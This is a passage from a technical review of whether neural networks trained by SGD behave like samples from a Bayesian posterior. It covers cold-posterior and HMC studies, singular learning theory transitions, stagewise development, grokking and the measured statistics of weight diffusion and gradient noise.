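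The two papers reach different conclusions about whether SGD adds anything beyond the architecture. Peleg and Hein's result for width is direct evidence against the endpoint claim on small samples, because a difference in average test error means the two distributions over functions differ. The result doesn't contradict the MNIST result, where the training set was far larger and the correlation grew tighter with more data. Even a perfect match in average test error would not establish the claim, since different distributions over functions can have the same average error.

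### Cold posteriors

For larger networks, researchers have to sample the posterior over weights with a Markov chain. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues did this in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), using SGLD with momentum for ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They raised the whole posterior to the power $1/T$, so that $T=1$ gives ordinary Bayesian inference, and then averaged the predictions of the sampled networks.

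At $T=1$ this average predicted worse than a single network trained by SGD. Accuracy improved markedly below $T=0.1$, and at $T=0.0001$ the average was better than the SGD network. For a text classifier trained on IMDb reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and his co-authors called this improvement at low temperatures the cold posterior effect. Lowering $T$ to 0.0001 amounts to counting every training example 10,000 times, which has no Bayesian justification.

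Earlier papers had also used low temperatures. Wenzel and colleagues traced one case to an implementation mistake and another to inadvertent tempering in the original code. Their checks suggested that their sampler was accurate, and $T=1$ gave the best predictions on synthetic labels drawn from the model. These results pointed to a mismatch between the Bayesian model and the real data.

The result meant that the $\beta=1$ posterior was a poor stand-in for SGD in these networks. If trained networks were samples from that posterior, their average test performance would match that of other samples from it, and averaging the predictions of many samples would normally improve on a single one. The endpoint claim could still hold at a lower temperature.

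### Long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used far more computation to sample the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the loss surface. Each step gives the particle a random push, follows it for a long distance, and then accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that corrects for numerical error. HMC computes the gradient on the full dataset, so it has no minibatch noise, and with enough steps it samples the exact posterior.

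For CIFAR-10 they ran three chains on 512 specialised processors. Each sample took 70,248 gradient evaluations, and the experiment needed as much computation as 60 million epochs of SGD. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept the next 240. They also modified ResNet-20 to give it a proper posterior. They replaced batch normalisation, which makes the prediction for one example depend on other examples, and used a smoother activation function.

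At $T=1$, the averaged HMC predictions were more accurate than those of either a single SGD network or an ensemble of 50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Izmailov and colleagues traced the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of each image. When they reran the earlier study's code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. Augmentation gives the network more information than the nominal $n$ examples contain, so a lower temperature partly corrects for the undercount.

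The ensemble of SGD networks is the more useful comparison for the endpoint claim. If separate runs reach each function with a frequency proportional to its posterior probability, the average over many runs should approach the average over the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues found that the ensemble's predictions were about as close to HMC's as those of SGLD, a method designed to sample the posterior, but that both differed from HMC's.

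The differences were clearest on corrupted CIFAR-10 test images. When the corruption was severe, even a single SGD network was more accurate than the HMC average, a gap that ordinary test images would not have revealed. Lowering the posterior's temperature made the HMC predictions considerably more robust, another sign that a colder posterior may describe trained networks better.

### Whether the chains covered the posterior

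These differences are evidence against the endpoint claim only if HMC sampled the posterior accurately. Lucius Bushnaq argued four years later, in *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, that it had not. He thinks networks generalise because simple functions occupy exponentially more weight space than complex ones, so he expects exact Bayesian inference to do at least as well as SGD. He therefore suspects that the chains spent too much time in small basins, where solutions generalise poorly.

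Bushnaq's evidence comes from diagnostics in the paper by Izmailov and colleagues, which compared the variation between chains with the variation within each chain. For predictions on CIFAR-10, 91% of the values passed a standard threshold. Most weights showed no sign of trouble, but some varied far more between chains than within them. Bushnaq argues that the chains need to mix in weight space, because the posterior is defined there.

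His premise is partly mistaken, because HMC predicted better than SGD on ordinary test images and worse only on corrupted ones. Exact Bayesian inference is guaranteed to predict best only on average over data drawn from the assumed prior and model, and corrupted images violate that assumption. His suggestion that the chains jump rapidly from basin to basin is also doubtful, because a correct HMC chain that moved freely between basins would visit each one in proportion to its posterior probability. A more likely failure is that each chain stays in the connected region where it started. Poor mixing in some weights doesn't prove this, because chains that settle into different orderings of the same hidden units would also differ in their weights.

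Stronger evidence comes from the chains' predictions. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, reanalysed the published HMC samples. All three chains predicted the same class for 90% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but for fewer than 60% of images with some kinds of corruption. To see how much of the disagreement came from having few samples, they created artificial chains by repeatedly resampling the first chain. These agreed on more than 94% of images in every dataset. Resampling treats successive samples as independent, so it may understate the uncertainty within a chain, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

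Sharma and colleagues conclude that the chains don't faithfully represent the posterior's predictions. So Bushnaq's conclusion is probably right, at least for unusual images, even though his explanation has problems. The HMC results are therefore weak evidence against the endpoint claim on the corrupted images, where the chains disagree most and where HMC and SGD also differed most. They are better evidence on ordinary test images, where the chains mostly agree.

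### Choosing the inverse temperature

Neural networks do not generally need a cold posterior. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ng, van der Heide and colleagues, 2024) reports a growing recognition among researchers that colder is not always better. It also gives an example in which $\beta=1$ is not the best choice even though the model is correct.

Comparing temperatures across these papers also requires checking what each paper tempers. Wenzel and his co-authors raise both the likelihood and the prior to the power $1/T$, whereas the Gibbs posterior tempers only the likelihood. If the prior is Gaussian with variance $\alpha^2$, their posterior at temperature $T$ is a Gibbs posterior with $\beta=1/T$ and prior variance $T\alpha^2$. At $T=0.01$, the loss has 100 times the weight it has at $T=1$, and the prior's standard deviation is ten times smaller.

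The temperature that gives the best predictions need not be the one that best describes SGD. Ng and colleagues use a result from singular learning theory for the average test loss of the posterior's averaged predictions,

$$L_{\min}+\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{\lambda-\nu(\beta)}{\beta}+\nu(\beta)\right],$$

up to terms that shrink faster than $1/n$. Here $L_{\min}$ is the lowest loss the model can reach, $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and $\nu(\beta)$ is the singular fluctuation, which reflects how much predictions for individual examples vary across the posterior. In a correct regular model with $d$ weights, both $\lambda$ and $\nu$ equal $d/2$, so $\beta$ cancels and the average test loss is $L_{\min}+d/(2n)$ at every temperature. Posteriors with $\beta=1$ and $\beta=100$ would predict almost equally well, although the first is ten times wider. Test performance then gives no guide to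 which of them resembles SGD. In a degenerate model the temperature can matter, but nobody knows in general how $\nu$ depends on it.

If $\beta$ is meant to represent SGD, it has to be estimated from measurements of SGD, and different measurements can give different values. One option is to match the training loss. Posterior samples have an average loss about $\lambda/(n\beta)$ above the minimum. In a hypothetical network with $\lambda=5{,}000$ and $n=50{,}000$, this excess is 0.1 at $\beta=1$. If SGD ends only 0.001 above the minimum, matching it requires $\beta=100$. This is one reason networks trained to a very low loss may resemble samples from a cold posterior, regardless of which temperature gives the best predictions.

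The temperature can also be chosen to match the spread of the weights late in training. For isotropic gradient noise of variance $c$, the quadratic theory gives a temperature of $\eta nc/(2B)$. With $\eta=0.1$, $n=50{,}000$ and $B=128$, this is about $20c$, which is below 1 only if $c$ is below about 0.05. If the learning rate falls to zero at the end of training, this temperature also falls to zero, but the proportion of runs in each basin does not change. So a temperature that describes the spread within a basin may not describe how the endpoints are distributed across basins.

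The Gaussian-process comparison requires a perfect fit, so it doesn't involve choosing a $\beta$ for classification error. The agreement with SGD in that comparison may not carry over to a posterior sampled at a finite $\beta$.

### Predictions from a posterior, tested on trained networks

Recent theories derive what a typical posterior sample looks like and then check whether trained networks have the same features. The result depends heavily on how the researchers train the networks. In *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026) predict how similar a recurrent network's internal activity is at different times, and their predictions become more accurate as the networks get wider. But they train those networks with SGLD, which samples the posterior by design. They describe this as a naive approximation to SGD. The agreement therefore supports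 their calculation of the posterior but doesn't test whether ordinary training resembles sampling from it.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, go further by also training with Adam in the standard way. They study copy heads, attention heads that look at the previous token. In language models, a copy head supplies the first half of an induction head, the circuit that continues repeated sequences. Their network has a single attention layer, and its task is to output the previous token at each position.

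They integrate the posterior over the network's weights, which leaves a distribution over attention patterns. By symmetry, they reduce each pattern to a mixture of two,

$$G=\hat c_1\,\frac{\mathbf 1}{L}+\hat c_G\,\frac{G^*}{\sqrt L},$$

where $L$ is now the length of the sequence, $\mathbf 1$ is a matrix of ones, which attends equally to every token, and $G^*$ attends only to the previous token. The posterior then depends on two numbers, $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_G$. The prior and the training data pull them in different directions, and the most probable pattern changes as the number of training sequences grows.

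With standard softmax attention, the change is sudden. The negative log-posterior has two minima, one close to uniform attention and one close to copying. They are equally deep at about 300 training sequences, and beyond that the copying minimum is deeper, so the most probable pattern jumps from near-uniform attention to near-copying in a first-order transition. Linear attention, which omits the softmax, starts to attend uniformly through a continuous, second-order transition and then shifts gradually towards copying.

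Lavie and colleagues report finding the predicted transition both with posterior sampling and with Adam. This is a more demanding test than matching average test error, because the theory predicts how much data the network needs and whether the change is sudden. The test covers only the end of training, since the theory varies the number of training sequences and not the number of steps. The calculation makes strong assumptions, including a very wide network and label noise that is large compared with the network's errors, so it does not guarantee the agreement with Adam.

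However, the comparison with Adam leaves out runs that got stuck in poor minima, which weakens it as a test of the endpoint claim. Stuck runs are a natural outcome near a first-order transition, because the minimum near uniform attention can remain after the copying minimum has become deeper, and a run that reaches the first may never reach the second. Such runs contradict the endpoint claim, but not the calculation by Lavie and his co-authors, who define the posterior's preferred pattern separately from whether an optimiser reaches it.

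Suppose that with 400 training sequences, 60 of 100 runs learn to copy and 40 stay near uniform attention, while the posterior gives almost all its probability to copying. Removing the 40 stuck runs makes training and the posterior appear to agree perfectly, even though only 60% of all runs found the favoured pattern. The filtered comparison can still reveal a disagreement, for instance if runs learned to copy with far fewer than 300 sequences, or if none did with far more. It therefore tests which solution successful runs reach at each amount of data. Testing the endpoint claim as well would require comparing the fraction of stuck runs at each training-set size with the posterior probability of the region where they stopped.

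## Stages of training compared with Bayesian transitions

The copy-head experiment tested only finished networks, so it leaves open whether a training run goes through its stages in the same order as the posterior shifts its concentration from one region to another as the data grow.

### A Bayesian transition in a toy model

A Bayesian transition happens where the free energies $nL+\lambda\log n$ of two regions are equal. If region 1 has the higher loss and region 2 the higher learning coefficient, the posterior moves from region 1 to region 2 at the sample size where

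$$\frac{n}{\log n}=\frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{L_1-L_2}.$$

Chen and colleagues studied this in the toy model of superposition, a small network trained to compress six inputs into two numbers and then reconstruct all six. Only one input is non-zero at a time. Each input has a two-dimensional weight vector and a bias, for 18 parameters in all. At many of the points where the gradient is zero, $k$ of the vectors point to the corners of a regular polygon and the network ignores the other inputs. Such a point is called a $k$-gon.

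For the 5-gon and the 6-gon, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is half the number of directions in which the loss changes. Rotating the 6-gon doesn't change its loss, which leaves 17 of the 18 directions and gives $\lambda=8.5$. The loss of the 5-gon is unaffected by rotation and by small changes to the unused arrow (two numbers) and its bias, which leaves 14 directions and gives $\lambda=7$. The 5-gon has a loss of 0.06874 and the 6-gon 0.04819, so the formula predicts a transition near 445 examples. But the 6-gon has larger weights, which a standard Gaussian prior penalises, and including this penalty raises the prediction to 601.

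| Examples $n$ | Odds between the two polygons, with the prior included |
|---|---|
| 300 | 170 to 1 for the 5-gon |
| 500 | 6 to 1 for the 5-gon |
| 601 | Even |
| 700 | 6 to 1 for the 6-gon |
| 1,000 | 1,700 to 1 for the 6-gon |

Chen and his co-authors then sampled the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, using ten datasets at each sample size, and found that the 6-gon replaced the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples. The likelihood printed in the paper has a factor of one half that the loss omits, and with that factor the formula would put the transition near 1,300. The formula therefore agrees with the sampling result only if the sampler also omitted the factor, which needs checking.

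### Training steps in place of examples

A training run on a fixed dataset has only one posterior, which puts the most probability on the same region from the first step to the last. The claim that stages of training correspond to Bayesian transitions therefore has to treat the number of training steps as a stand-in for the number of examples.

A quadratic loss gives this substitution some support. Suppose the weights start at zero and the prior is a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ centred there. Along a direction with curvature $a$, gradient descent covers a fraction $1-e^{-a\eta S}$ of the distance to the minimum in $S$ small steps. The posterior mean lies a fraction $u/(1+u)$ of the way there, with $u=n\beta\sigma^2a$. Both fractions rise from zero towards one, and do so sooner in directions with higher curvature, so $\eta S$ plays much the same role as $n\beta\sigma^2$. But the change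 along each direction is gradual, so this argument doesn't explain sudden moves between regions.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different conversion for reinforcement learning. After $S$ steps with $B$ episodes each, $BS$ episodes have influenced the weights, so the paper sets $n=BS$. This suits reinforcement learning better than training on a fixed dataset, because each step collects new episodes. The conversion depends on the batch size, whereas the one from the quadratic argument depends on the learning rate. The paper describes the precise relation between the posterior and SGD as an open problem.

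Very long training doesn't necessarily lead to the region with the most posterior probability either. Lavie and colleagues point out that the result can depend on the order in which training time goes to infinity and noise goes to zero. The run can stay stuck in a local minimum if the noise goes to zero first, but not if training time goes to infinity while some noise remains.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

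Chen and his co-authors also trained the toy model with SGD, using 1,000 examples, minibatches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005 for 4,500 epochs. They started each run near a 4-gon to make plateaus at high loss more likely. In about a quarter of 30 runs, the loss stayed close to the value for one known critical point and then dropped to the value for another. The LLC estimate rose at each drop, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". They found plateaus at the same critical points in 400 runs that started from posterior samples at $n=100$, although starting from those samples makes agreement with the posterior more likely.

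From these results they proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that if training moves from one region to another, the posterior makes a transition between the same two regions at some sample size. Eight different transitions occurred in training. Some involve variants of the polygons that have a positive bias on an unused input or a large negative bias that switches off a corner.

| Transition | In SGD training | In the posterior |
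|---|---|---|
| 4-gon with one positive bias to 5-gon | Observed | Formula predicts it at about 380 examples |
| 5-gon to 5-gon with a positive bias | Observed | Formula predicts it at about 1,600 examples |
| Four transitions between 4-gon variants | Observed | Formula suggests that they occur |
| Two other transitions between 4-gon variants | Observed | Inconclusive |
| 5-gon to 6-gon | Not observed | Formula predicts it at 601; samples show it at 600–700 |

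Under the hypothesis, transitions in training have Bayesian antecedents, but a Bayesian transition need not occur in training, for instance if a high barrier separates the regions. The missing transition to the 6-gon therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis. It also doesn't predict when a training transition will occur, or in what share of runs. However, the transition that sampling confirmed most clearly never occurred under SGD. For the transitions that did occur, the evidence of a Bayesian antecedent is the free energy formula, often with estimated learning coefficients.

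An antecedent can also be a very minor change in the posterior. The 5-gon with a positive bias becomes more probable than the plain 5-gon at 1,600 examples, but by then the 6-gon is more than 100 million times as probable as either. Chen et al. count this swap as a transition, although the posterior never concentrates on the region that SGD entered. The SGD runs also used only 1,000 examples. At that size, the plain 5-gon is about 30 times as probable as the variant under the formula, yet training moved from the plain 5-gon to the variant. Raising $\beta$ above about 1.6 would remove this conflict, but that value would need to be justified from measurements of SGD.

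Chen et al. also show that, if the prior terms cancel, each successive Bayesian transition must lower the loss by less per unit of added $\lambda$ than the one before. The SGD sequences fit this condition. The move to the 5-gon lowers the loss by 0.018 per unit of $\lambda$, and the later move to its variant lowers it by 0.005. This fit is better evidence for the stage claim than matching individual transitions, because it concerns their order.

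### Language models and regression transformers

In a larger network nobody can list the regions in advance. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore began by estimating the LLC throughout the training of a 3-million-parameter language model and a 50,000-parameter transformer that learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. They divided each run into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve, then looked for changes in what the network did.

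The language model went through five stages of training. It learned which token tends to follow which in the first stage and common longer sequences in the second. One part of its induction circuit formed in the third stage and the other in the fourth. The regression model first learned the best prediction it could make without using the examples in its input, then learned to use those examples, and later specialised to the kind of data it saw in training. Runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages. In the regression model, statistics of the Hessian did not show the boundaries between stages as clearly.

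Hoogland and his co-authors drew the stage boundaries first and then matched the stages to behaviour, and they describe the Bayesian process as an analogy that informs their method. The study shows that the LLC and behaviour tend to change together, but it doesn't test whether a posterior would move between the same regions as $n$ grows.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of the study, says that in mid-2023 he used the free energy formula to predict one feature of the curves, the stages in which the LLC falls while the loss stays nearly constant. One stage of the language model and two of the regression model fit this description. The posterior can also shift to a simpler region without a change in loss. If two regions have equal loss, but the prior favours the more complex one by a constant amount $c$ in free energy, the posterior comes to favour the simpler region when $\log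 n$ exceeds $c$ divided by the difference in $\lambda$.

This flexibility makes the stage claim harder to refute. Loss can fall while the LLC rises, and the LLC can fall without a drop in loss. With suitable constant terms, both can fall together. Unless someone calculates or measures those terms beforehand, the direction of change in the LLC is at most weak evidence for or against a Bayesian transition.

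### Reinforcement learning

Elliott and her co-authors proved a version of the free energy formula for reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss. Regret is the gap between the best achievable average return and the return the network gets. They then predicted that regret would drop suddenly between plateaus and that the LLC would rise during those drops.

They tested these predictions on a network with 15 convolutional layers that steers a mouse to a piece of cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. In one example, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the training episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. The network first moved up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. The LLC estimate rose at each change. In the first phase it averaged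 28.4, with a spread of 5.7, across 25 random seeds.

Both predictions succeeded, but neither was very risky. Other researchers had already seen stages in reinforcement learning, and the LLC had already risen as loss fell in the toy model of superposition. In every run, the LLC also declined gradually during the final phase while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, and neither prediction covered that decline.

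### Influence at transitions

Lee and colleagues derived a less obvious prediction. Suppose the posterior divides its probability between two regions, with a share $\pi$ in one of them. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the regions in the average loss on example $i$. The covariance between the losses on two examples is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)=(\text{average covariance within the regions})+\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\Delta_j .$$

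The last term is largest when $\pi=1/2$, where it is 25 times its value at $\pi=0.99$. Since the Bayesian influence function is the negative of this covariance, the influence of one example on another can peak in the middle of a transition and can change sign.

Lee and her co-authors tested this in a two-layer linear network that learns the features of various animals and plants. Training on "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, and hurt while it was learning to tell mammals from birds. Influence peaked as the network began to learn each new distinction. They also removed an example for only a short part of training, which changed the loss most when the example's influence was at its peak. In language models, the influence of structurally important tokens, such as delimiters, changed at known stages of training.

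The peaks are real, but the two-region posterior probably didn't cause them. In the linear network, Lee and her co-authors sampled a local posterior with a pull of strength $\gamma=5{,}000$, which on its own lets each weight move by only about 0.014. The samples are therefore unlikely to cover both the region before a transition and the region after it, so the term with $\pi(1-\pi)$ should be close to zero. The dynamics of gradient descent in linear networks provide another explanation for the peaks.

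### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does badly on new data until much later, when it improves abruptly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* examines this in networks with one hidden layer and a quadratic activation, trained on addition modulo a prime $p$. In the main experiment, with $p=53$, 1,024 hidden units and 100 random seeds, the average LLC estimate rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new data improved. Training accuracy hardly changed while the estimate fell.

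The paper explicitly does not equate sample size with training time. It uses the posterior to determine which of two solutions is preferable, and attributes the timing of the move between them to the optimiser. On this reading, grokking occurs when a training run slowly approaches a region that already has higher probability under a fixed posterior. This is closer to the endpoint claim than to the stage claim.

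The paper's formulas also don't establish that the generalising solution is simpler. With $K$ hidden units, they give the memorising solution an LLC of at most $pK/2$ and the generalising one an LLC of $K(3p-1)/2$. In the main experiment these are about 27,000 and 81,000, whereas the simpler solution should have the lower LLC. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the formula for memorising treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the second-layer weights. The value for generalising would also be lower if many hidden units were redundant. The evidence that the LLC falls therefore comes from the estimates made during training.

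### Stages from gradient descent alone

Deep linear networks learn in stages even under gradient descent without noise. If such a network learns to reproduce a matrix from small starting weights, it learns the matrix's singular directions one after another, the strongest first. In a two-layer network, the learned amplitude $w$ of a direction with strength $s$ follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=2w(s-w),$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. Growth is slow while $w$ is small, then fast, then slow again as $w$ approaches $s$. From a starting value $w_0$, the amplitude reaches half of $s$ at

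$$t_{1/2}=\frac{1}{2s}\log\!\left(\frac{s}{w_0}-1\right).$$

With $w_0=0.001$, a direction of strength 2 is half learned at $t=1.9$ and one of strength 1 at $t=3.5$. Between these times the loss plateaus because the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The free energy formula doesn't apply directly to such a plateau, because it assumes that each region contains its own minimum.

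Corlouer and colleagues studied how SGD noise affects this process. In a six-layer network with five singular directions to learn, SGD learned them in the same order as gradient descent but took longer. The noise along a direction peaks before the network has fully learned it. Their formula without label noise puts the peak at the point where a two-layer network has learned half of the direction's strength, or a four-layer network 60%. The noise therefore indicates how far learning has progressed, but it doesn't create the stages. They also cite experiments in which convolutional networks and transformers reached the same solution whether training began with high noise or used low noise throughout.

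Much of the evidence for the stage claim fits this account equally well. Each escape from a saddle lowers the loss and raises the rank of the learned matrix, so complexity rises as loss falls. The strongest direction is learned first, so later escapes lower the loss by less. Chen and his co-authors acknowledge that research on deep linear networks had already found a general trend towards lower loss and higher complexity.

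The same equation can produce peaks in influence. Take $s=1$ and $w_0=0.001$, and suppose that an extra example makes the direction 1% stronger. At the end of training, the learned amplitude is 1% higher. Halfway through the rise, it is 4% higher, because the stronger direction also starts to grow earlier. Removing an example therefore changes the amplitude most during a transition, even though the calculation involves no posterior.

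### Observations that would separate the two accounts

The Bayesian and dynamical accounts both predict stages in which the loss falls and the local learning coefficient (LLC) rises, so observing more of these stages won't decide between them. To distinguish them, an experiment has to change something that affects the posterior and the training dynamics differently.

| Change to the experiment | If stages follow the posterior | If stages follow gradient dynamics |
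|---|---|---|
| Start a weak direction with a larger amplitude | The order of stages stays the same | The weak direction can come first |
| Double the batch size on fresh data, at the same learning rate | Transitions take half as many steps, if $n=BS$ | Transitions take about the same number of steps |
| Start the toy model at the 6-gon and train on 300 examples | The network tends to return to the 5-gon | The network stays, because the 5-gon has a higher loss |

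In the two-layer example, raising the weaker direction's starting amplitude from 0.001 to 0.1 moves its halfway point from 3.5 to 1.1, ahead of the stronger direction's, at 1.9. The posterior has no starting amplitude, so this change cannot affect it. The 6-gon test is informative mainly if the network returns. If the network stays, the cause could be a barrier that SGD would cross in a longer run.

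Murfet accepts that some of the proposed direct relations between SGD and Bayesian learning are false. He still expects the relative posterior probabilities of regions to govern the statistics of SGD trajectories "to a significant degree", but says this remains to be shown. No single experiment can refute this expectation until someone specifies which statistics and how large a degree.

Critics object that SGD is a different process from Bayesian learning, and that the free energy formula may not describe the posterior of a large network. One critic suspects that networks with many more weights than examples already generalise when $n$ is still too small for the formula's main terms to dominate. Murfet replies that expansions of this kind often work at moderate $n$ and that experiments are needed to settle the question. The formula worked in the toy model, though the prior moved the predicted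 transition from 445 examples to 601. That model had more than 30 examples per weight at the transition, whereas the networks in the main grokking experiment had at least 58 weights per example.

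## Measurements of weights late in training, and optimisers used in practice

Researchers can test the local claim by training a network on after its loss has levelled off and measuring how far the weights wander. At a constant learning rate, the quadratic theory makes a prediction. Along a direction of curvature $a$, where the weights have stationary variance $s$, the mean squared displacement after $t$ steps is

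$$2s\left(1-e^{-\eta a t}\right).$$

At first it grows in proportion to $t$, as in Brownian motion. After about $1/(\eta a)$ steps it levels off, because the curvature of the loss limits how far the weights move.

### How far the weights travel

In *Rethinking the limiting dynamics of SGD*, Kunin and colleagues (2021) trained five convolutional networks for 10 more epochs after their performance on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had converged. The distance travelled by the weights kept growing as a power of the number of steps. Physicists call this anomalous diffusion when the power differs from that of Brownian motion.

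Kunin and his co-authors explain this measurement with a quadratic loss and Gaussian noise. The curvature of the loss varies widely between directions, and the displacement along each direction levels off at its own time. Suppose that $s$ is the same in every direction and that the number of directions with curvature near $a$ falls off as $a^{-q}$, with $q$ between 1 and 2. Summing the formula above over all directions then gives a total squared displacement that grows as $t^{q-1}$ until even the flattest directions level off. The measurement therefore contradicts the assumption that the run has become stationary in every direction, but not necessarily the rest of the quadratic theory.

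In ResNet-18, one of the five networks, the motion was also roughly isotropic. The quadratic theory predicts this when the gradient noise covariance $C$ is proportional to the Hessian $A$. Isotropic noise, which the Gibbs posterior requires, would have spread the weights more widely along flatter directions.

Chen, Qu and Gong (2020), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, followed whole training runs. Their main example is ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10, trained by plain SGD for 500 epochs, or about 24,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.1 and minibatches of 1,024. They measured the mean squared displacement of the weights between pairs of steps inside windows of 1,000 steps. Early in training, it grew faster with the separation between steps than in Brownian motion, with an exponent above 1 except at short separations. After about step 21,000 the exponent was 0.78,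 and the motion was still slower than Brownian when they extended a run to 5,000 epochs. An exponent of 0.78 for squared displacement corresponds to 0.39 for displacement, which is within the range that Hennick and De Baerdemacker fitted to small language models.

Chen, Qu and Gong attribute the fast early phase to occasional big jumps, which they think help SGD escape from sharp minima. A steady drift is a simpler explanation. If the weights move at velocity $v$ while ordinary noise spreads them, the squared displacement over $\tau$ steps is $v^2\tau^2+2D\tau$, whose exponent rises from 1 towards 2 as $\tau$ grows, without any jumps. At a learning rate of 0.001 they found an exponent of 2 during the first 5,000 steps, the value for motion in a straight line. Even in the slow phase, the exponent rose above 1 for separations of more than 532 steps, or about 11 epochs, so some drift may have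 remained. The early phase contradicts the assumption that the run is already near its stationary distribution. The later exponent of 0.78 could come from a spread of curvatures, with $q=1.78$ in the formula above.

### Larger fluctuations along steeper directions

The Gibbs posterior is widest in the directions where the loss is flattest. Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, found that under SGD the weights vary least in those directions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on MNIST, using minibatches of 50 and a learning rate of 0.1 in the main run. Once the loss was changing only slowly, they recorded the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers for 10 epochs, or 12,000 steps. They then used principal component analysis to find perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the weights varied along each.

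For each direction they measured the width $F$ of the region in which the loss stays below $e$ times its value at the solution. Near the solution the loss was approximately $L_0\,e^{4\theta^2/F^2}$, where $\theta$ is the distance moved. Its curvature is therefore $8L_0/F^2$, and the posterior variance along that direction would be proportional to $F^2$. Instead, the variance under SGD fell as the width increased, roughly in proportion to $F^{-4}$, at several batch sizes and learning rates.

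Part of the explanation is that 10 epochs may be too short for the weights to equilibrate. Feng and Tu point out that equilibration takes a long time when the loss is small. Before then, the curvature has had little effect on the weights, so their variance in a fixed window depends only on the strength of the noise. The following table gives the relation that the quadratic theory predicts in each case.

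| Gradient noise variance | Variance of the weights at equilibrium | Variance long before equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Same in every direction | $F^2$ | Same in every direction |
| Proportional to curvature | Same in every direction | $F^{-2}$ |
| Proportional to squared curvature | $F^{-2}$ | $F^{-4}$ |

Feng and Tu found that the weights vary less along flatter directions. Isotropic noise never produces this pattern, whether or not the weights have equilibrated, so the finding is evidence against isotropic noise even if their measurement window was short. A local posterior cannot produce it either, because its variance along a direction with curvature $a$ is $1/(n\beta a+\gamma)$, which never increases with $a$, whatever the values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

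The exponent is harder to explain. Feng and Tu estimated the noise and found it roughly proportional to curvature, which puts their network in the middle row of the table and predicts $F^{-2}$. They attribute the gap between this prediction and the measured exponent to approximations in their theory. *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions* (2022) treats each minibatch loss as the full loss shifted sideways by a random amount. The gradient error is then the Hessian times the shift, so the noise covariance is proportional to $A^2$. This covariance would give $F^{-4}$ before equilibrium, but it disagrees with the noise Feng and Tu measured. Corlouer and colleagues note that others have since derived an inverse relation between fluctuations and flatness in two-layer linear networks.

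The loss had no minimum along the direction in which the weights varied most. Moving along it mainly widened the gap between the correct class's output and the others, and the loss fell as $L\approx L_0e^{-b\theta}$. Gradient descent on this loss gives $dL/dt=-\eta b^2L^2$, so the loss shrinks as $1/t$ and the weights move a distance proportional to $\log t$. Without weight decay or some other restraint, the weights have no stationary distribution in that direction.

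### Shuffled minibatches

The quadratic theory also assumes that the noise at each step is independent of earlier noise. Most programs shuffle the dataset and work through it once per epoch, so if one minibatch contains more than its share of some kind of example, the remaining minibatches of that epoch contain fewer. If an epoch has $N$ minibatches and the weights barely move during it, the gradient errors sum to zero over the epoch, and any two have a correlation of $-1/(N-1)$.

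Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated the effect on a quadratic loss for SGD with momentum. Above a certain curvature, the variance of the weights is the same as for independent noise, while below it the variance is much smaller. The continuous-time version without momentum shows why. With $x=\eta aN$, shuffling multiplies the stationary variance by

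$$1-\frac{2\,(x-1+e^{-x})}{x^2}.$$

This is 0.82 at $x=10$, 0.26 at $x=1$ and 0.03 at $x=0.1$. The errors cancel before the weights have moved far, so noise cannot build up along directions that take many epochs to equilibrate. On CIFAR-10 with $B=128$ and $\eta=0.1$, an epoch has 391 steps, and $x$ is below 1 for curvatures under about 0.026.

Shuffling weakens the local claim even when the noise has the same variance $c$ in every direction. As the curvature approaches zero, the posterior variance grows without limit unless the Gaussian pull stops it, whereas SGD's variance levels off at $\eta^2cN/(6B)$. SGD's variance still never falls as the direction gets flatter, so shuffling with isotropic noise would not explain Feng and Tu's result. If the noise is proportional to curvature, however, shuffling gives a variance proportional to $F^{-2}$ in the flat directions, even after SGD reaches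 equilibrium.

### The dispute over heavy-tailed noise

The measurements so far concern the size of the noise in each direction, but there is also a dispute about how often the noise takes extreme values. In 2019 Simsekli, Sagun and Gurbuzbalaban proposed that gradient noise in deep networks follows an $\alpha$-stable distribution, for which the probability of a value larger than $x$ falls only as $x^{-\alpha}$. For $\alpha<2$ the variance is infinite, so the matrix $C$ would not exist and the quadratic theory could not be applied.

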